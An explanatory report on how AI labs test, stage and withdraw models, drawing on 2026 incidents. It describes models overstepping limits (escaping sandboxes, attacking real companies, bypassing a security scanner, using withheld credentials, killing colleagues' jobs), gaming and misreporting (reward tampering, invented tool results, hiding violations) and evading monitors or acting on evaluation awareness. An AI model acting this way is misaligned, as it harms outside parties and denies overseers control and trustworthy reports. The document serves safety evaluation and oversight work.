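A cybersecurity evaluation often combines conditions that a lab would hesitate to allow anywhere else, even though testing looks like the safest access level because the model has no customers and little to do with company systems. The developer switches off the safeguards to see what the model can do, instructs it to attack something, and leaves it to work for hours, in thousands of separate runs. The evaluation rewards persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles.

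In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Mowshowitz observes that most of the harm at OpenAI was incidental, including some corruption of the training process. A lab that tests only for deliberate sabotage would miss much of this harm, even though it could be just as bad for the lab's research.

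The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it eventually identified four incidents, all in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

| Model | What happened | What Anthropic later concluded |
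|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | No more severe than the others, on a preliminary look |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copying user data and deleting records | It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated outside accounts | It stopped once it realised the systems were real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode |
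| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | It disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real |

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so sealing the environment properly would not have been the remedy.

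Anthropic was slow to notice its own cases. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. In August, while gathering material for an independent review by METR, staff came across more transcripts that the search had missed. These included the Opus 4.6 incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

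Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This suggests that few serious cases were missed, though the reviewer was again a model from the same family.

The delay also affects how much weight to give the earlier tests. Labs normally run these exercises before release. If the Mythos 5 run followed that pattern, the transcripts already contained evidence of the model's worst known behaviour when Anthropic published the system card in June and put the risk from misalignment at "very low". By September Anthropic had raised its estimate to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

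### Why the models went ahead

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. Anthropic later decided that it had relied too much on those statements. In a fuller analysis, it blamed the faulty setup and two forms of misalignment: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

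The best evidence comes from re-running Mythos 5 from particular points in the incident with altered information. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results without the preceding context were also much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Being in the middle of the task had somehow distorted the model's judgement. Opus 4.7 responded better to correction, and went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

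In these cases, the belief that it was an exercise, or at least the claim to believe it, served as an excuse for behaving badly. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is the opposite, that a model behaves well because it suspects a test. A lab therefore can't assume that such suspicion only makes results look too good.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise to see whether newer models had the same fault. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The 30% is hard to interpret because a model does no harm by attacking a system it has correctly identified as fake. However, the Mythos 5 incident shows that a model's judgment about whether a system is fake can be unreliable.

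Training may explain part of the problem, since rewarding cheating can produce behaviour of this kind. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside infrastructure and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this extra training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. However, Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which had not become more frequent over the training runs the company examined.

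The company had known for months that some of its training environments were flawed. In April, it froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as exploitable scoring and broken tasks. Some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed automated warnings as false alarms.

### Pauses and new safeguards

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own cybersecurity evaluations. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August, the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending manual review or a better monitor.

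The main addition was a classifier that monitors evaluations live. If a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task, and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal exercises into stronger sandboxes and had unreleased models search those sandboxes for weaknesses. A check of recent internal evaluations found that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, though none had led to a break-in to outside systems.

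Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had analysed in depth. The new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour, and the cybersecurity classifiers on its public Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. A different monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on that reasoning and classified the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on the model's account without checking it repeats the model's mistakes, so it needs separate evidence, such as a record of network traffic.

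Anthropic now asks outside organisations to follow a set of practices when they test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, and it applies the same practices internally. By default, these evaluations must have no internet access, and testers should verify this before each one. Testers should also give the model its limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If the setup is faulty and the model does have access, the instruction still applies, but the description is false and gives the model a reason to doubt everything else it sees.

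Good isolation would probably have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, because internet access had been left open. It is a weaker safeguard against incidents like OpenAI's, where models escaped a sealed sandbox. A sandbox also failed during outside testing of Mythos 5.1, when the model exploited a flaw to read files beyond its environment, although Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

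### A checklist for the first promotion

The steps below put containment before any demanding test and leave time to fix the tests. They are based on Anthropic's retrospective and its rules for outside testers, with some additions.

1. **Rehearse on an earlier version.** Run every test on an older snapshot to find broken tasks, faulty scoring and missing logs. Keep those results separate from the candidate's.
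2. **Fix the candidate and close off other access.** Record its exact identifier and block it from agentic tools, with a named list of testers.
3. **Check the sandbox.** Confirm that there is no route to the internet and that access keys are stored outside. Then have the candidate try to get out under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
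4. **Set tasks that can be completed.** Confirm that a solution exists within the permitted limits, since agents look elsewhere when a task is impossible. Write those limits as instructions, and give the model a working way to abort.
5. **Switch on live monitoring.** The monitor should know what the exercise permits, see network activity as well as the model's reasoning, and be able to end a run without waiting for a person.
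6. **Run the quick, broad tests.** These include the automated audit, the checks for sandbagging and evasion, and the security specialists' attempts at provoking theft. A serious failure here ends the review early and saves the cost of the rest.
7. **Run long tests in the real agent software.** Use copies of genuine company code, and let some runs last as long as the longest task staff will be allowed to set. If the proposed access level permits 30-hour runs, a 24-hour review is too short.
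8. **Test for evaluation awareness.** Repeat the most important scenarios with the model's sense of being in a test suppressed, and look separately at the scenarios it found most suspicious.
9. **Search all the transcripts before deciding.** A sample is too likely to miss a rare event. Look first for unexpected contact with outside systems, which a simple automated scan can flag.
10. **Write one recommendation.** It should state the access level the evidence supports, the tests that the team skipped, and any objections. It should also give the number and length of the runs, so that the person who signs can see how rare a failure would have to be to escape notice.

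## Forecasting a candidate's behaviour from past use

Most tests of a candidate use situations that someone invented or chose for their difficulty. They can show that a model is capable of behaving badly, but they give little indication of how often it will do so in ordinary work. A lab with a model already in service can also draw test material from everything people have recently asked that model to do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method that replays those requests with the candidate.

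### How the simulation works

OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by having it answer users' past conversations before release. For example, OpenAI takes a recent conversation with GPT-5.2, removes anything that identifies the user, deletes GPT-5.2's answer and everything after it, and has GPT-5.4 answer instead. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, then checks the new answer and the reasoning behind it for misbehaviour. OpenAI repeats this with hundreds of thousands of randomly chosen conversations and uses the rate of each kind of misbehaviour as its forecast. An automated audit also searches the new answers for faults that aren't yet on the grader's list. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compares the rates.

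*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) applied this to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours, of which eleven concern content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine concern the model's conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, so the rates may not hold for those groups.

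Because the requests are real, the candidate gets few hints that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones as evaluations, but almost all of the traditional tests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before the team first looked at the outcomes. Its main results use the revised forecasts and retrospective forecasts for earlier models.

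The team measured error by dividing the larger of the forecast and true rates by the smaller. If the true rate is 10, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both off by a factor of 1.5. The median error was a factor of 1.5, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
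|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. OpenAI forecast that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was off by a factor of 21. However, OpenAI correctly forecast before release that invented tool results would become three times as common.

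OpenAI compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One used the difficult prompts that OpenAI already runs for its system cards, which are real requests that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI estimated GPT-5.4's real rates of disallowed content from its scores on these prompts, using the past relationship between scores and real rates. This was possible for nine kinds of disallowed content, and the simulation gave the better estimate for six of them. In 13 cases across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, compared with seven for the difficult prompts.

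Difficult prompts can underestimate how often a model will fail in real use. GPT-5.4 passed all the difficult prompts about help with non-violent crime, which implied a failure rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, close to the simulation's forecast of 12.0.

The simulation had more difficulty beating the assumption that a new model will behave exactly like the previous one. It did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The team scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the observed count. If the forecast probability is *p*, and *K* out of *N* replies show the behaviour, the penalty is −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*, and lower is better. Common behaviours have a large effect on this score, so the 2.5-fold miss on false statements of fact hurt the simulation's result more than the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. The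 formula doesn't account for how much harm a behaviour does.

The simulation predicted the new rate better than the old rate did for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine that changed less. OpenAI considers the large changes most important, which seems right, since a lab mainly wants warning of them. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change a lot, so a signatory can't trust the simulation only in those cases. A more practical rule would be to compare the forecast with the old rate and read the transcripts wherever the two differ widely. For GPT-5.4, that would have flagged both invented tool results and calculator hacking.

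The statistical evidence is still weak. The forecasts of 6 March, the only ones OpenAI made before release, did not significantly beat either baseline (p = 0.13 against difficult prompts and 0.64 against the old rates, where the usual threshold for significance is 0.05). The final comparison with difficult prompts reached p = 0.047, but only after the team had corrected an error having already seen the outcomes, so Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmation.

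Most of the largest errors seem fixable. The team replayed GPT-5.4's conversations using GPT-5.4 itself, which should have reproduced the real rates, and found that the biggest errors came more from differences between the test setup and the live product than from changes in what users asked for. With a perfect copy of the live setup, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

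For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI dealt with this problem by replaying the same conversations with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, and comparing the two simulations, so that faults in the setup would affect both and partly cancel out. However, it had changed the setup so much since April that it couldn't fairly check its published GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened. In its forum announcement of the research, the team calls for safety evaluations to be "forecasts with post-release scorecards", but a lab can't score its forecasts if it replaces the setup before checking them. It could avoid this by keeping the old setup running until it has checked the last forecast made with it.

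### From a rate to a number of incidents

Even a low forecast rate can mean many cases if the model is heavily used. At a rate of 10 in 100,000, a new version that produces two million replies a week would show the forecast behaviour in about 200 of them.

| If the true rate is | Per 100,000 replies | Incidents a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times lower than forecast | 6.7 | 133 |
| As forecast | 10 | 200 |
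| 1.5 times higher than forecast | 15 | 300 |
| 15 times higher than forecast | 150 | 3,000 |

The range from 133 to 300 is too narrow to serve as a safety margin, because 1.5-fold is the median error and about half of all forecasts miss by more. The last row uses a 15-fold error, about the size of OpenAI's worst. The person who signs off should therefore ask whether 3,000 incidents a week would be tolerable. They probably would be if the incidents are clumsy requests for confirmation. If they are deleted files, the lab could start with 20,000 replies a week, where even a 15-fold error would mean about 30 incidents.

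### Simulating coding agents

Replaying a chat is fairly simple because the candidate mostly has to write an answer. Replaying a coding agent's session is harder because the agent reads files, runs commands and contacts servers, and the files and servers may have changed since the original session. Giving an untested candidate access to the live systems could also cause the damage the lab is trying to forecast.

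OpenAI instead has another language model simulate each tool's responses. The company tested this on roughly 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used Codex and for which it could recover the full state of the code. The simulator had access to the original session, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run commands in a copy of the codebase from the time of the session.

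A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, though it also strengthened the judge. In later system cards, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the error rate was about 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The simulations are realistic, but a newer judge can still detect some differences.

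OpenAI used the method to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on its employees' coding work. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. It more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, and started making changes when the user had only asked a question. OpenAI grades severity from 0 to 4, and level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Both models reached level 3 in about 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4.

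This supports letting GPT-5.5 take over GPT-5.4's coding work, with closer attention to the habits that had worsened. It is weaker evidence for a first promotion, because some of the replayed sessions came from staff who were already using a pre-final version of GPT-5.5. The monitor that graded the sessions could also underrate new kinds of misbehaviour. When OpenAI simulated one by removing a known kind from the monitor's instructions, the monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or above but fewer than half at level 3, and people mainly reviewed levels 3 and 4 at the time.

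GPT-5.6 Sol provided a better check on the agent forecasts. In the simulation, it took more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use by staff. In one real case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. The forecast pointed to a real deterioration, but this is only one comparison, and some of the replayed sessions again came from a pre-final version of the new model.

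### What past use can't reveal

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Most of its samples contained about 200,000 conversations, so a behaviour at that rate would turn up once on average, and there is a 37% chance that it wouldn't turn up at all. In the example above, with two million replies a week, the same behaviour would occur about ten times. Larger samples help, but even a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, but they haven't yet done this, and they still recommend adversarial testing for rare disasters.

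The automated audit has a similar limit. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. But this fault was fairly common, and it was the only new one in the period studied.

Old conversations also leave out requests that people didn't make because the old model couldn't handle them. If a new version can work alone for two days, staff will start giving it two-day tasks, and a replay of last month's one-hour tasks won't show what it does on the second day. In its earlier post on long-running models, OpenAI wrote that a useful evaluation should match real sessions in both length and variety. The simulation regenerates only the model's next turn. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but OpenAI says it may still matter for realism. The method is therefore much better suited to a new version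 taking over its predecessor's work than to a model being given new powers. In July 2026, the month OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 forecasts, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Ordinary coding sessions are very unlikely to have contained a comparable situation.

The grader may also miss misbehaviour that the model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning. A deleted database is visible in the record of actions, but deliberately poor research can look like an honest mistake unless the reasoning shows that it was deliberate. This makes the results for GPT-6 Astra harder to interpret. In a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counted 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be due to chance. But the card also reports that Astra was less likely to write down incriminating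 information and better at controlling what its reasoning contained, so some of the drop could be due to misbehaviour that the grader missed.

Astra also mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When all tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion were excluded, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out suspicions that a model didn't voice. The problem seems to be growing. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

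### Public chats and outside auditors

The method depends on private conversations, which outsiders can't see. To test whether public conversations would work, OpenAI repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset of chats that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat simulation also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the conversations were two or three years old.

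Auditors usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in forecasts of misaligned conduct from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found a much larger increase for concealing uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

They also found that forecasts from WildChat were far less accurate for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. On an unadjusted measure, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. An outside auditor could therefore use public chats to check a lab's claims about harassment or self-harm, but would learn little from them about whether a version is fit to run unattended on the lab's own systems.

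Public chats allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four labs and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This could mean that ordinary chats carry information about more serious misalignment, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults. The researchers don't know which explanation is right. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would be a better test.

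## Limited use, monitoring and the power to withdraw

To learn how a model will handle work that no model has been given before, a lab has to let some people use the new version for real tasks, because replaying old requests can't test that kind of work. To keep the possible damage tolerable, labs widen access in steps, and stop or go back if a step turns out badly.

### What each step needs

Suppose a fault appears once in 2,000 sessions, staff recognise the pattern after five cases, and they then need two days to withdraw the version. With 50,000 sessions a day, the fifth case comes within hours, but about 50 more follow before the withdrawal is complete. With 500 sessions a day, the fifth case takes about 20 days to appear, and on average less than one more follows. Limiting use to 500 sessions a day therefore reduces the number of incidents to about a tenth, but the lab learns of the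 fault almost three weeks later, when it may already have the next version ready.

A step toward wider access is useful only if the lab can learn from it and act on what it learns. The lab needs a named group of users with a fixed set of tools, logs that the model can't alter, a monitor that can stop a session as well as record it, and a tested way to withdraw access. It should also write down beforehand what results would justify expanding access further. Otherwise, access tends to widen just because people like the model.

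OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in steps in September 2026. According to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. A few days can be enough to expose a common fault, but a fault that appears only in long sessions or unusual tasks will probably take longer to find, so the lab has to look for such faults during internal use.

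### OpenAI's long-running model

The fullest public account of a lab withdrawing a model and later restoring it concerns OpenAI's model for long-running tasks. This general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. A limited number of staff used it under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

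In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then followed the contest's instructions instead. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

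In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model found a way past the scanner and stated that this was its aim. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a safeguard that approves or blocks single actions was poorly suited to catching the plan.

OpenAI paused access and turned these failures, which its evaluations had missed, into new tests. It reports that when the model improved on those tests, it also behaved more safely in real use, but it gives no figures for the improvement.

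OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI therefore brought back a different version from the one it had paused.

OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session and looks for signs that the model is getting round a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Having the user decide is quick, and the user often knows best what the task required. But the user also wants the task finished, so someone else should decide whether to resume after a serious alert.

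### The evidence for restoring access

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. By 20 July 2026, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

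OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or how many actions the safeguards missed. A small set can make a monitor look more reliable than it is. A monitor that misses one serious case in ten still has a 12% chance of catching all of 20 replayed cases (0.9^20). The replay also used failures that OpenAI already knew about when it designed the safeguards, so it reveals little about whether they would catch new kinds of failure. And a replay tests the monitor only if the model misbehaves again, which OpenAI acknowledges may not happen, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction of the original setting.

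The low-severity label also needs a closer look, since some of the missed actions did little harm partly because they failed. In one case, the model connected to other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on a machine, but the command timed out. A lab that wants early warning should grade what the model attempted as well as what it achieved.

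The quiet weeks afterwards are encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions they included either. It had also made the first safeguards deliberately conservative, then kept adjusting them to interrupt people less. It says the adjustments didn't weaken the safeguards, but publishes no test of the adjusted system. The evidence seems enough to justify the limited, monitored access that OpenAI restored, but it would not have been enough to justify unattended work on a large scale.

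OpenAI has since made both steps more formal. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring of complete sessions and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. The company also extended its misalignment monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power. However, in adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors, so monitored use is becoming weaker evidence while labs are relying on it more.

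### Incidents in Mythos Preview's internal use

Anthropic moved Claude Mythos Preview from a small testing group to widespread internal use after its 24-hour review, so its first real trial was not very limited. Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents. Early versions of the model posted internal material where outsiders could see it, used credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, and shut down colleagues' evaluation jobs despite a warning to be careful. In rare cases, these versions tried to hide what they had done.

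Anthropic's automated monitoring gave these rates. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long session contains many of them.

| Conduct | Reported rate | In the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction to finish a task | Under 0.01% of completions | No separate rate |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% of completions | No separate rate |
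| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Under 0.0002% of completions | No clear case found |
| Sharing confidential material through pages that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% of completions | Still occurred |
| Clear cover-ups of a violation | Under one in a million coding transcripts | No clear case found |
| Trying to manipulate an AI judge of its work | Fewer than 10 cases | None found |

Some of these rates are measured per completion, which makes them look smaller than a user would find them. If a session has 200 completions and each has a 0.01% chance of containing an attempt to get round a restriction, about 2% of sessions would contain at least one (1 − 0.9999^200). The real share is probably lower, because 0.01% is a ceiling and the attempts probably cluster in a few difficult sessions. But a lab should also report rates per session, because people assign work by the session.

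The attempts were most common when the model lacked the access its task required, or when a bug or an outage stopped it from working normally. Staff can therefore address part of the problem through configuration, by giving the model the access a task needs or telling it to stop and report when it can't proceed.

Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response and added classifiers and network controls against the leaks. Nearly all the significant incidents, and all the most severe ones, involved earlier versions. The final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake, but Anthropic hasn't seen it misbehave as severely. This is good evidence that limited use can improve a model, but weaker evidence about how safe the final version is, because most of the experience came from earlier versions.

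In its account of the incidents, Anthropic describes retraining and new controls rather than a halt to internal use. It had no fixed rule for deciding when to halt. Its monitoring mostly happened after the fact. AI models screened most of the staff's agent use, and researchers read about 50 sessions a week. When the researchers found something strange, they reported it on the company's internal chat, and staff decided how much effort to put into investigating it. They were less likely to pursue a rare failure with no clear path to a major incident. This is a sensible way to ration time, but much of the purpose of this stage is to find rare failures. Anthropic also hadn't evaluated how well its follow-up investigations worked.

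Even so, Anthropic treats internal use as its main protection against models that behave well only in tests, since a model doing real work has no test to recognise. But ordinary work is less varied and less hostile than a purpose-built test. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to insert faults into code, but only under a particular pattern of repeated use. The company's alignment audit failed to detect this behaviour, the only failure in four such exercises, though its monitoring did catch it. Staff's usual work at the time wouldn't have triggered the behaviour, but a new tool could have. This is a strong reason to treat every major new tool as a further step, with the monitoring already running, even if the users and the version stay the same.

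### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A trial with real users can also mislead a lab if it measures the wrong thing. The small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update was an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers people preferred, and patterns of use. But people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings as a reward in training, which helped cause the sycophancy, so the trial partly repeated that mistake.

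The expert testers who had doubts were experienced model designers who spend time talking to each new version. They were concerned more about tone and style, and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI later said that trusting the numbers over these impressions was the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, two days later, it had recognised that something was wrong. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the rollout had taken a week, most of them would probably never have encountered the update.

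Before the withdrawal, OpenAI's tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track its progress. Afterwards, it promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a release even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which users could volunteer to try a model early.

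A decision in late September 2026 suggests that such doubts now carry more weight. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, at least temporarily, after its researchers raised concerns. The new version was more capable and more persistent in completing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" and that persistence had to be balanced against unauthorised behaviour. The conduct of OpenAI's agents was already under intense scrutiny that month.

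### Exposing people to an unproven model

An obvious objection to learning from limited use is that it exposes people to the model's failures. Staff may lose work to a reckless agent, and users in an A/B test may get bad advice without knowing that they have an experimental version. Limited use can also harm people outside the lab who had no say in it.

OpenAI argues that test conditions never perfectly match real use, and that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It sees a small, monitored deployment as the way to find the remaining faults before they reach many people. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview valuable enough, especially for defending software, to justify risks that seemed manageable. But it admits that it didn't know how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff, and says that such a surprise sets a concerning precedent.

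OpenAI is right that some faults appear only in use. Longer testing also carries risk, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. But OpenAI's reply depends on the deployment being limited. In the contest case, the model had few users but still reached the public internet, so restricting the number of users didn't reduce the harm. The reply also works much better for mistakes that someone can reverse, such as a bad edit to a file with a backup.

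To apply this approach fairly, a lab would start with people who have agreed to take part and with tasks whose results a person can undo. It would not let the model version publish, delete or spend money until the version had worked for a while without those powers. Anthropic urged its outside partners not to use Mythos Preview where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse, and the same advice applies inside the lab.

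### A way back that works

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that after the most severe alerts, on-call staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is the right default, because a doubtful case leads to a pause. The company also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. One of its teams had noticed early signs of the trouble in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July hadn't understood their significance.

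OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a monitoring system that is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. Staff then need time to decide what to do, so a pause could come up to an hour after the activity comes to light. OpenAI was also building tools to halt evaluations by type of agent or task, and to end them automatically if the people on call don't respond.

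The arrangements soon failed. On 20 September, a model in a training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown didn't happen, and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that staff were then confused about whether the run should have stopped. Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, five times as long as the August rule allows for severe alerts.

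OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but detection is of little use without a clear plan for responding. The company then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own systems again to look for other gaps. It also decided not to resume training that model. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) points out that this was the second such pause in less than three months, and that the escape suggested the improvements made after the first pause were not enough.

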